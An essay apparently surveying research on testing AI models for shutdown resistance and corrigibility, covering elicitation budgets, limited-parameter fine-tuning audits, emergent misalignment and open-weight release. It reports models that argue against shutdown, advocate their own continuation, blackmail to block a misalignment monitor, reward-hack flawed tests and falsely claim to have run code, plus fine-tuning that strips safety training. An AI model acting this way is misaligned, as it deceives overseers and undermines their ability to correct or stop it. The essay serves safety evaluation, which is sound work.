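None of these three studies tested shutdown, and all used models from 2024 or earlier. They make the theorem's mechanism plausible but don't give values of α or β for any current agent.

A limit on prompt length helps only if the limit is tight. With β at 1, a model that reads 1,000 sentences of hostile text would stay below even odds only if α were under about 10⁻⁴³⁴. But an outsider who can plant just five sentences in a web page may have too little room, even if the agent can read whole books. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026), limits on prompts are a problem for honest users. Suppose a user wants one of K equally likely tasks, and the prompt carries at most B units of information about which one. The chance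 that the model picks the wrong task is at least:

1 − (B + log 2) / log K

With a million tasks and 10 bits of information, that is about 45%. This offers little reassurance about shutdown, because an attacker can use any character that resists it and doesn't need to pick out a particular one.

The theorem is also about text, and its guarantee covers only the model's next sentence. Wolf and colleagues say longer outputs would need a different scoring function. One sentence can be enough if it is a command the harness executes, but staying in operation for a night may take hundreds of correct steps. A prompt that brings out a hostile character doesn't give the model the skill to carry out those steps.

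The theorem also doesn't cover controls outside the model. A server can be set to end the process after an hour, whatever the value of α. A filter that blocks hostile prompts could also help. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that there are infinitely many such prompts, since anyone can lengthen one that works by adding harmless text. That rules out a complete list of them, but it doesn't rule out a filter that recognises them, just as a program can recognise any even number although there are infinitely many.

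### Unlimited fine-tuning fails every model

If a developer removed every resisting character, so that α was zero, prompts alone might never bring one out. Fine-tuning still could, because it can teach the model something new. With unlimited data and computing power, a person could keep training until nothing was left of the developer's work, or even replace all the model's weights with those of another model that already resists shutdown.

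In a worst-case test without limits, Fable 5 and Qwen both fail, and so does an untrained network of random numbers. The only networks that pass are too small to learn how to resist correction, so a failure shows only that the model can learn.

We can still compare models by how much training it takes to make them resist shutdown. If one model needs only 50 examples, while another needs 50,000 examples and a thousand times as much computing power, both fail the unlimited test. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone worried that a hobbyist with a rented computer might do the training.

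### Can anyone check an altered agent?

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent is still corrigible after somebody has tampered with it.

In Nayebi's proof, we take any computer program and build an agent that runs it and, if the program ever finishes, performs one forbidden action, such as disabling its off switch. The agent does nothing else, so it violates corrigibility exactly when the program finishes. We could therefore use a checker that worked on every agent to determine whether any given program will finish. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

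The result rules out a universal checker with no time limit. An engineer can still prove something about one particular agent, for instance that its process cannot run past its one-hour permission. Nayebi concludes that overseers must restrict which agents they allow, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of detection and response.

Nayebi also shows that checking an agent becomes manageable over a fixed number of steps. Under the proof's assumptions, a program that uses random sampling can do it in time that grows reasonably slowly with the agent's size and the number of steps. The extended version of the paper mentions horizons of thousands of tokens, the length of a typical adversarial test, but an overnight coding job can run far longer. Sampling can also miss rare failures.

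Even a perfect check of this kind would cover only one altered agent at a time. The worst-elicitable-character standard applies to every agent an attacker could make within the budget, and someone who fine-tunes models can keep making new ones. Checking a suspect copy before running it is still useful, but it can't show that nobody will ever make a bad copy.

### Accepting retraining and withstanding it

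The standard also conflicts with itself if the budget includes fine-tuning. A corrigible model accepts retraining, but a model passes this test only if retraining cannot make it resist. A model could ensure this itself only by resisting the people retraining it, and then it wouldn't be corrigible.

The blogger Scott Alexander encountered a version of this problem after writing about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude fought against retraining. Some readers complained that researchers would have raised the alarm whatever the result, a complaint he summarises in Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* as "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose". In these readers' view, researchers would warn either that an AI that fights attempts to turn it evil can also fight humans, or that anyone can turn it evil if it doesn't fight.

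Alexander replies that researchers had been asking for almost a decade for AIs that accept changes to their values, so they did not invent the demand after seeing the result. He says they want this because training will probably leave an AI with a messy collection of goals. If developers punish it for lying about whether it finished a Python program on time, it may learn not to lie about Python programs but still lie about other things. Developers plan to keep finding such gaps and training them away. An AI that resists changes to its goals can defeat this plan by hiding the gaps or pretending that the training worked.

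This is a good reason to prefer a model that accepts retraining, but the complaint is also right that such a model is easy to turn evil. The protection against that should come from limits on who can retrain the model, rather than from the model's own resistance. Similarly, a car should turn whichever way the driver steers, and it has a lock to keep thieves from driving it.

Some definitions of corrigibility allow for this by limiting whose changes a system has to accept. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) requires a goal that gives the agent no reason to avoid updates sent through "designated channels". To build such a goal, Hudson lets the agent refuse any update without penalty and sets its reward for each action to the reward it would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent then has no reason to spend effort preventing an update, and the bonus makes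 accepting the better choice. Holtman designed an agent that accepts changes from authorised people but has an incentive to protect the part of itself that makes it do so. He warns that hostile forces may still be strong enough to break that part.

Building a language model that makes this distinction reliably is harder. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone, and says that combining deference with safeguards against misuse is an unsolved problem. There is also no agreement on who has legitimate authority. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines corrigibility as cooperating with corrections by "developers or users", which could include anyone who has downloaded the weights.

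Even a perfect sense of authority would not help against that person. When he fine-tunes a model on a fixed set of examples, his software computes and applies the changes to the weights, and the model can't refuse. A model's character can influence its training only when the training depends on what the model does, as when the developer rewards or punishes its answers. So a disposition to fight retraining would mostly obstruct the developer, who trains in that way, and would do little to stop an outsider who fine-tunes on fixed examples.

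There is some evidence that such a disposition grows with model size. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how models ranked possible futures, including some in which their own preferences had been reversed, and found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. The study measured preferences, not actions, and Hudson notes that current training works because models either accept changes or are unable to resist them. A developer who finds a stronger disposition of this kind in a new model should count it as a failure of corrigibility, even if the values the model is defending are good.

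Researchers have tried to make weights on which fine-tuning works slowly or damages the model's other abilities. A model with such weights could still have a character that accepts every correction, because the obstacle comes from the mathematics of training and not from anything the character does. But the weights could also make the model harder for its developer to correct, and under the 2015 definition, a corrigible system preserves its programmers' ability to correct it. A developer can avoid most of this difficulty by keeping an ordinary copy of the weights, correcting that copy, and making it resistant to fine-tuning again before release.

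Controls on who may retrain a model change neither its character nor its weights. A company can keep the weights on its own servers, require two employees to approve each training run, and reject training data that teaches resistance. The model can then accept all retraining, because only authorised people can start it. A worst-case test of the deployed system should include these controls, since they are part of that system, but a test of the weights should be run as if the controls had failed.

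The conflict therefore disappears if nobody expects the character to protect itself from retraining. The character should accept authorised retraining, and either tamper-resistant weights or access controls should make unauthorised retraining difficult. Difficulty is a matter of degree, and a test can measure it only against a set limit on the attacker's resources.

### What a stated budget adds

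In the earlier example, the model's resisting part has a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt adds 1 to the log-odds. If this part always resists and the other part never does, then with a threshold of 1%, the model passes a test that allows 9 sentences of hostile text and fails one that allows 10. A second model, whose resisting part has a weight of one in a billion, passes tests that allow up to 16. A test with a limit of 12 sentences therefore distinguishes the two models, but both fail a test without a limit.

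Researchers who prove results about attacks on language models already tend to set such limits. *Mission Impossible* (2024) assumes an attacker who can shift the model's output only by a limited amount, and the attacker's chance of success grows with that amount. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates a certified radius, or how much an attacker can alter a request before the guarantee stops holding.

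A developer could report that testers limited to 12 sentences of planted text and 1,000 attempts, without access to the weights, found no context in which the model resisted shutdown more than 1% of the time. The developer could separately report how many fine-tuning examples and how much computing power it took before the model first failed, or cap the number of parameters that testers may change. The report should also include how long each test ran, since an agent that stops promptly in its first ten minutes may not do so after eight hours.

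One figure can't replace the others. A model may withstand long hostile prompts but fail after fine-tuning on a few examples, and a firm that rents it through an interface without fine-tuning has little reason to care about that weakness. Dollar budgets also go out of date. As computing gets cheaper, $1,000 pays for more training, so a model that passed a test with that budget in 2024 could fail with the same budget in 2026, even if it starts from the same weights.

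## How can a test tell a character that was drawn out from one that was trained in?

A stated budget shows how much training it took to make a model resist shutdown, but not whether the training created the resistance or brought out resistance that was already there. Either could be true of the outsider's fine-tuned copy of the firm's coding assistant.

Whether the resistance was drawn out or trained in doesn't change the verdict under the worst-elicitable-character standard, but it does affect how likely the firm's own assistant is to resist. If the original model already tended to resist in some situations, ordinary use might bring that out without an outsider. If the outsider's examples created the resistance, the firm's assistant is no more likely to resist than it was before.

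### Eliciting and teaching

Researchers first drew this distinction for capabilities, such as solving maths problems. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) separates fine-tuning that elicits a capability, by making structure already in the model easier to use, from fine-tuning that teaches a capability the model lacked. The two cases can look identical before fine-tuning. A model that never learned long division scores zero on a division test, and so does a model that can do it but fails to identify the task.

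A test can tell the two apart by how little training is needed to produce the character. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. A hundred parameters can hardly store a new skill, so most of the skill must already have been in the model. *Bits That Count*, a later study, measures the information learned in training instead of the number of parameters trained. It reports that when a capability is latent, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

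The mixture in Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives a rough idea of why eliciting is cheap. If a resisting character already has a weight of α, picking it out takes about this many bits of information:

log₂(1/α)

If α is one in a million, that is about 20 bits, as much information as a six-digit number holds. Teaching a model a character it can't yet write takes far more, because the training has to specify how the character behaves in many situations. Real training is less efficient than this, but the comparison explains why fast learning is a sign that the character was already there.

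If asked, nearly any current model can already write a character that resists shutdown. An auditor therefore wants to know whether the model tends to produce one without being asked.

### Fine-tuning a fraction of the parameters

Kane, Jiao and colleagues extended the idea from abilities to tendencies in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their testers collect a few hundred examples of a behaviour they suspect, pick a random fraction p of the trainable parameters, and fine-tune only those, usually for 100 steps. Every few steps, another model scores the replies to new prompts for how strongly they show the behaviour. The testers then repeat the run with all the trainable parameters and calculate a ratio, which the researchers call recovered elicitability:

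R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all of them)

A value near 1 means that a small part of the parameters was enough. The value means little without a control, which can be another model that the testers believe lacks the tendency, or the same model trained on an unrelated behaviour. The test can't distinguish between them if p is so small that no model learns anything or so large that every model learns everything. The useful range in these experiments was mostly 3% to 25%. The trainable parameters were a small set of weights added to the model, so 5% of them is a tiny share of the model's total weights.

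The researchers began with habits that they had trained into models themselves. They made five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. One model in each pair had a bad habit that appeared only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its replies. The other, a control, was trained on the same prompts but always with a good reply. The bad habits were agreeing with flawed arguments, leaving out obvious risks, stopping partway through a list, recommending the tempting short-term option, and arguing against the shutdown of an AI system.

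In one training example for the last habit, an executive whose company will run out of money in six months asks for help announcing the cancellation of an AI documentation tool that costs $95,000 a year. The good reply tidies up his announcement, while the bad one rewrites it as an argument for reconsidering the cancellation, with an estimate that doing the work by hand would cost about $180,000.

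The team then fine-tuned all ten models on 450 open examples of the relevant habit, leaving out the instructions that triggered it. When 5% of the parameters were trained, the model with the hidden habit showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs, including the one for shutdown. For most habits, the gap was widest when 3% to 10% of the parameters were trained.

They also compared the five models with one another, which is closer to a real audit because an auditor has no copy of the model without the habit. Four of the five learned their own habit, but not the others, almost as strongly at 5% as under full training. The fifth model already left lists unfinished, but neither it nor the other four learned that habit well at 5%, so slow learning doesn't prove that a tendency is absent.

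The shutdown result has a weak control, because that model had been trained to accept shutdown even under the instructions that triggered its twin. Part of the gap between the two models may therefore reflect how firmly the control had learned to accept shutdown. An unmodified Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned alongside them, would have shown how large that part was.

A further experiment avoids this problem. It used seven models from AuditBench, a collection that other researchers had built by giving Qwen3-14B hidden habits and then training it not to admit to them. Although the new examples were only related to each hidden habit, the method separated all seven models from the original Qwen3-14B, which served as the control, most clearly at 10% to 20%. But none of the seven had resistance to shutdown as its hidden habit. The team had also chosen them from thirteen because they showed their habits clearly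 when triggered, so the result is weak evidence about faint tendencies.

### Tendencies that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues also tried the method on two models with odd behaviour that no researcher had put there. Google's Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. The table gives the results of training 5% of the parameters, along with two control behaviours for each model.

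| Model | Behaviour | Known tendency? | R at 5% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Apparent distress | Yes | 0.89 (0.60 to 1.27) |
| Gemma | Answering in Greek | No | 0.00 |
| Gemma | Constant references to birds | No | 0.00 |
| Qwen | Claiming to have run code | Yes | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.78) |
| Qwen | Lashing out in anger | No | 0.00 |
| Qwen | Recommending hard drugs | No | 0.00 |

The Qwen result is more convincing because it could be checked against another group's automated search for prompts that make the model misbehave. The search found prompts that produce false claims about running code, but none for angry outbursts in about a million attempts and none for drug recommendations in about 920,000. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored at most 1 out of 100 on all three behaviours, so the test prompts alone would not have distinguished them. Outbursts first appeared when 10% of the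 parameters were trained, and drug recommendations at 15%.

Gemma's 0.89 needs some correction. The model already scored 15 for distress before any training, and 0 for Greek and birds. Its distress score rose to 35 with 5% of the parameters and 39 with all of them. If we count only the rise, the ratio is:

(35 − 15) / (39 − 15) ≈ 0.83

Full training had also raised the score to 61 after 20 steps before it fell to 39. Measured against that peak, the same rise gives an R of only about 0.43. The controls stay at or near zero by any of these measures, so the comparison with them holds, but no fixed value of R should be taken as proof of a hidden tendency.

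Another explanation for such results is that some behaviours are easier to learn. A false claim to have run code reads much like an ordinary helpful answer, while developers train models specifically not to abuse people or push drugs. A model with no particular tendency to lie about code might therefore still learn that lie first. Comparing different models on the same behaviour addresses this objection, and Gemma passed that test too. Training 15% to 25% of the parameters recovered distress in Gemma, but not in Qwen3-32B or OLMo-3.1-32B. For the false claims about code, the researchers compared behaviours but not models. An audit for shutdown resistance would need to compare both.

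The direct evidence on shutdown comes from models with 8 billion parameters and a planted habit, and it concerns arguments in text, not acts of resistance. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often their method raises a false alarm or misses a real tendency, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Testers also need examples of the behaviour, so they have to know what they are looking for. Even then, an operator would learn from a positive result only that r(c) is probably high in some situation, not which one.

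The lack of action seems fairly easy to fix. Instead of judging text, testers could count the agents that keep working after a stop order, as in ShutdownMod. Biyani and colleagues suggest something close to this when they propose running their test on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned.

### Confessions from models with nothing to confess

Before trying limited-parameter fine-tuning on the five pairs, Kane and colleagues tried two less demanding methods that auditors already use. In one, the tester writes the opening words of the assistant's answer and lets the model continue. In the other, the tester drops the chat format and has the model continue a document about the assistant, so that it writes as an outside observer. Safety training shaped the assistant, so it may affect other characters less. The researchers used five prompts of each kind per habit and collected 100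 replies to every prompt from every model. They found no detectable difference in how often models with a hidden habit and models without it showed signs of it.

By Bayes' rule, a result that is equally likely with and without a hidden tendency doesn't change the odds that a model has it. Suppose an auditor thinks that one model in ten hides a tendency to resist shutdown, and that a certain prompt gets 60% of models to admit to this tendency, whether or not they have it. After a model admits to it, the chance that the model has the tendency is still one in ten.

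The design of the prompts explains much of this. They assumed the model had the habit and left it to explain why, and any fluent model can complete a sentence of that kind. The judge counted any reply that admitted to the habit, described it or offered a cause for it, without checking whether the model behaved that way. So the experiment shows that a confession obtained this way is worthless as evidence of a hidden tendency. These experiments don't show whether the same is true when a character prompt makes an agent carry on after a real stop order.

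In a worst-case test that uses character prompts, whether it matters if the resisting character was hidden or improvised depends on what the tester claims. If the claim is that a person with a given budget can make the agent ignore a stop order, one context in which it reliably does so is enough, and the character's origin doesn't matter. If the claim is that the prompts exposed a tendency the model already had, the tester should also run them on a model known to lack that tendency and report the difference in how often the two models ignore the order. If there is no difference, the tester has shown only that both models can write a character who resists.

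### Resistance that nobody asked for

Fine-tuning for some other purpose can also change how a model responds to people's control over it. In the best-known case, training on insecure code produced hostile answers about unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control experiment in which the original experimenters presented nearly the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Because the code barely changed, the difference must come from what the examples imply about the person who wrote it. A critic who fine-tunes a model and gets an agent that resists shutdown could run the same kind of control.

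Nadaf then tested whether the bad character was there before the fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same replies twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as the words of a careful one, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. The difference was much the same across four unrelated subjects. Removing this difference from the model's activity throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut broadly misaligned replies from 27.7% to none, while removing a random part of the activity of the same size had no effect. Adding the difference to the original model's activity produced misaligned replies up to 45.4% of the time.

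This is good evidence that the harmful training drew on something already in the model. It doesn't show whether this came from the pretraining text or the developer's post-training, because Nadaf started from a finished chat model. Removing the activity also kept the model from learning the narrow bad habit in its training data, so part of the effect may come from the model learning less overall. The rates cover misaligned replies of any kind, so they don't measure resistance to shutdown specifically.

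An experiment on cheating comes closer to corrigibility. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that cheating earned the reward. They then put the model in a scenario where a company is about to install a misalignment monitor and the model has material it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. Blocking a monitor can hide reasons for ordering a shutdown, though it isn't the same as resisting one. Averaged over this scenario and nine other measures, the models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned, while models trained on a repaired version of the problems did not.

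Jose and Stastny also told some models during training that cheating was acceptable. These models also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to. As with the security course, the behaviour was the same and only its meaning had changed. The finding isn't settled, because another group gave other models similar permission and found no measurable benefit.

The researchers then tried to give the permission in advance, by training models on about 56,000 invented documents that present cheating as harmless. The models came to describe cheating favourably and kept to that view under hostile questioning. But once they learned to cheat, they became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. In the monitoring scenario, the documents made the models behave somewhat worse even before any cheating.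 The models' stated attitudes would have led a developer to expect the opposite, so asking a model what it believes is a poor way to predict what later training will bring out of it.

*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models began to express sadness about shutdown, a dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a wish for autonomy, none of which appeared explicitly in the training text. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in two open-weight models. All of the models stayed cooperative on practical tasks, so a test that checks only whether an agent stops might not detect the change.

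A trait can spread far from its training data even when it was trained in deliberately, so spread alone doesn't show that the trait was already in the model. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that were trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving, then tested in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. The trait carried over, most strongly when the training examples gave the fullest first-person reasons for continuing. In one scenario, a user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that it stay available through a migration. The judge scored this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, as clear advocacy without refusal or deception. The training may also have drawn on characters from fiction, but the trait's spread can't settle whether it did.

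### When the default character changes by accident

All this matters to defenders of the default-character standard too, because outsiders aren't the only ones who fine-tune models. Firms also fine-tune their own assistants. Suppose the firm trains its coding assistant on a year of its programmers' work. Once the new version is deployed, whatever character it presents is the default. The earlier result of one failure in 1,000 sessions was measured on a model that the firm no longer runs.

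Even fine-tuning on harmless data can change how a model answers questions about being controlled. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on mathematics and programming, then compared them with the originals on fifteen aspects of alignment. The tests included two-choice questions about survival and about accepting modification or shutdown. When the models learned by imitating worked solutions, the average result moved by 4.96 percentage points, and the group of measures that includes corrigibility and survival was among the most affected. When they learned by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, the average result moved by 1.53 points.

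Of the 60 results, 28 moved in the better direction and 30 in the worse. Those labels are doubtful for corrigibility, because the study lists a lower rate of accepting modification as the better result. The size of the shifts is therefore more informative than their direction. If a five-percentage-point rise in resistance carried over from answers to actions, an assistant that ignored 0.1% of stop orders would ignore 5.1%, about five times the firm's limit. The rise may well not carry over, but the firm can't find out from the old test.

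More dramatic accidents seem less common. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models developed emergent misalignment consistently, and larger models were more prone to it. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Elcock and colleagues are more doubtful about stopping early, because much of the drift they measured had appeared by the time the models had learned the task. The two studies measured different things, so both may be right. In Elcock's experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions worked better. At its strongest setting, it cut average drift from 4.68 to 2.29 points.

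A model can also change internally without showing misalignment on a test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that learned to cheat on programming tasks but still scored 0% for misalignment on the study's main test. However, a feature associated with a "toxic persona" had become more active inside the model. The researchers suggest that this could serve as an early warning.

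A firm that fine-tunes its assistant should therefore repeat the shutdown test on the new version, with enough sessions to detect a difference. If failures rise from 1 to 10 in 1,000 independent sessions per version, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 1% of the time. A rise from 1 to 4 is much weaker evidence of a change, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven more than a third of the time.

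If the rise is real, the firm can withdraw the new version without knowing where the resistance came from, but it needs to know in order to repair that version. If the training data taught the assistant to keep going when told to stop, perhaps because the programmers' logs are full of jobs that continued after someone asked for a halt, the firm can fix the problem by cleaning the data. If the data only drew out a tendency already in the weights, the next round of fine-tuning may draw it out again, and the firm would do better to start from a different model.

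## What does releasing the weights change under each standard?

The firm with the coding assistant can withdraw a version that ignores too many stop orders, because every copy runs on its own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them, because even if it deletes the file from its website, anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep running, altering and sharing it.

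*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) identified five properties that set open models apart, as summarised in *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025). More people can access them, and users can customise them further and run them on their own machines. The developer can't withdraw access and sees less of how people use them. All five properties affect who can stop a model and which character there is to judge.

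### Who controls a copy

A hosted assistant runs on the developer's servers, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface. A developer can also let people download a model's weights, either the assistant weights from after post-training or the base weights from before it, when the model can only continue text.

| | Hosted assistant | Published assistant weights | Published base weights |
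|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the default character? | The developer, with some adjustment by customers | The developer at first, then whoever runs the copy | Whoever builds an assistant |
| Who can fine-tune it? | The developer, and customers if it lets them | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power |
| Who can monitor it? | The developer | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |
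| Who can stop a running copy? | The developer, and customers for their own sessions | Whoever runs the copy or controls the machine | Whoever runs the copy or controls the machine |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | Not from people who have it | Not from people who have it |
| Default-character standard | Judges one assistant across its customers' settings | Needs a separate verdict for each altered copy | Has nothing to judge until someone builds an assistant |
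| Worst-elicitable-character standard | Budget covers prompts and any fine-tuning on offer | Budget covers any change to the weights | Budget covers any change, but a prompt may be enough |

Hosted and published models differ less in the fine-tuning row than people often assume. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a study in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples. This worked on Llama-2, an open model, and on the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. The paper concludes that restricting the distribution of weights does not fix the more basic weakness.

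If a company sells fine-tuning, a worst-case test of its hosted model should include that service. But the company can inspect a customer's training data, test the resulting model and delete it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, and that providers of closed models have more control and monitoring. Someone with their own copy of the weights can also use methods that no fine-tuning service offers, such as editing the weights directly or merging them with another model's.

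### The loss of central shutdown

People can still stop a model after its weights are published. Whoever runs a copy can end the process or cut the power, and may be better able to do so than a customer of a hosted service, who depends on the provider's controls. They also keep a working model if the developer closes the service, which matters to a hospital that relies on it.

What disappears is the developer's ability to stop every copy when the people running them can't or won't. Suppose an agent turns out to ignore stop orders during database migrations. If the developer hosts the agent, it can replace the model for every customer in one evening. If 10,000 operators run their own copies, and each month a fifth of those still on the old version replace it, the number still running it after six months is:

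10,000 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 2,600

The developer can't contact most of these operators, and some may have forgotten that the agent is running.

For a hosted assistant, the default-character standard averages over one product's stop requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers who plan to publish weights to think instead about the whole distribution of versions that other people may make. The average then becomes:

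Σ w(v) · R(v), summed over all versions v

The overall resistance rate is the average of each version's rate, R(v), weighted by the share of authorised stop requests that go to that version, w(v). Suppose 90% of requests go to unaltered copies, which resist 0.1% of them. Another 9% go to copies fine-tuned for ordinary work, which resist 1%, and the last 1% go to copies deliberately trained to resist, which resist 90%. The overall rate is then 1.08%, and five-sixths of it comes from the copies trained to resist.

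A developer deciding whether to publish the weights has reason to care about that figure, although it can only guess at the shares. An operator with an unaltered copy doesn't, because his agent resists 0.1% of requests whatever other people do with their copies. A published test of the original assistant is useful to him until he fine-tunes his copy. The same is true of Biyani and colleagues' results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

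### What is there to judge in a base model?

A base model has no default character until somebody writes a prompt that sets up an assistant or trains the model further. Until then there is also no deployment and no stop request, so the set D in the default-character formula is empty, and the average over it is undefined rather than zero. A developer therefore can't say that its base model passes because nobody has seen it fail.

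Base models already contain some of the material for an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an experiment on the base versions of Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public. Researchers took the internal direction that marks Assistant-like behaviour in the finished models and steered the base models along it, which tended to make them write as helpful humans. Post-training seems to add the idea that this helpful character is an AI. A helpful human character may have no settled response to being switched off, because the question doesn't normally come up for humans.

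A judge could repair the default-character standard to cover base weights in three ways. The judge could consider how the model typically continues a text, consider the assistants people are likely to build from it, or decline to give a verdict.

A base model's typical continuations are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If the text is a novel in which a ship's computer has locked out the crew, a continuation in which the computer refuses to shut down is just a good prediction. Most text also contains no order to stop. The judge therefore has to narrow the question, most naturally by telling the base model that it is an AI and seeing what it does.

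Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested language models on 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The misaligned action would serve many possible goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. On the larger set of questions, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time.

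The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, but this may mostly reflect the lack of a consistent preference. Choosing at random between the two options would give 50%. Always picking the first answer would too, since Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, and the ordinary model had the strongest bias towards one position. The comparison between models is better evidence. A model trained without most text about AI chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, so training on that text moved the ordinary model's answers in the wrong direction.

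The differences became much larger when Tice and colleagues added invented documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. The table shows how often six of their models chose the misaligned action, both as base models and after identical post-training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Most of it removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
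| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad examples added at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good examples added at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |

The models at 0.9% and 73.5% differ only in the last 1% or so of their training. A developer can therefore change a base model's typical continuation late and with little training, perhaps without much effect on the assistants people later build. The model with good examples added at the end rose from 0.9% to 15.2% after post-training. The one with bad examples throughout ranked fifth of the six as a base model and third after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

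The two columns still agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.77, though for only six models. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern. Its base models, trained in different ways, scored close together, and most of the gap between them appeared only after post-training, so a test of the base model alone could have missed most of the difference. Neither study measured actual shutdowns, and Tice and colleagues note that their models are too weak to test as agents.

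**The assistants people foreseeably build** are better to test, since those are the systems someone will later need to stop. A developer could turn its base model into several assistants by the usual methods, put each in a harness and interrupt its work, as in ShutdownMod. The developer would also have to vary the instructions. On the same set of questions, Llama-2 7B chose the misaligned action 44.1% of the time with no special instructions and 18.8% when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. That one-sentence instruction, which the builder writes and the developer never sees, made more difference than post-training made to Tice and colleagues' ordinary model.

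McDermid and colleagues' problem with the electric motor applies here too, because nobody can list every assistant that people will build. The developer can test the most common kinds and say which ones it tested. Anyone building a different kind then knows they have to run their own test.

**Withholding the verdict** is the most accurate answer to the narrow question of whether a base model is corrigible by default. But a developer could then avoid all scrutiny by publishing base weights and letting someone else publish an assistant the next day. The two remaining repairs work best together. The developer doesn't call the base model corrigible or incorrigible, but reports how the likely assistants respond to shutdown.

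The worst-elicitable-character standard still applies to a base model, because it doesn't require a default character. A capable base model will usually fail it after very little effort at elicitation, since it hasn't had the post-training that makes characters who resist being stopped less likely to appear. How much danger releasing the base weights adds depends on what else the developer has published. If the assistant weights are already public, someone who can retrain them gains little from the base weights. Someone who can only write prompts gains more, because the base model hasn't been trained to accept being stopped.

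### OpenAI's test of its own open models

Developers who publish weights have often tested only the version they publish, mainly by counting how often it refuses dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this testing is flawed because a determined attacker will alter the model first. Before their employer, OpenAI, released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, they fine-tuned the larger one to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

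The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, could collect specialised data, and had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods, so the test probably went beyond what most attackers could do. They did not release the altered weights.

Training the model to stop refusing cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. Training it to be more capable achieved less. In biology, the altered model improved on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. But it scored below o3, an OpenAI model whose weights the company hadn't published, on every main benchmark except one, where it led by one point. In cybersecurity it barely improved, and neither it nor o3 completed any attack in simulated networks without hints.

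OpenAI judges such results against a threshold it calls "High", meaning capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model didn't reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to publish.

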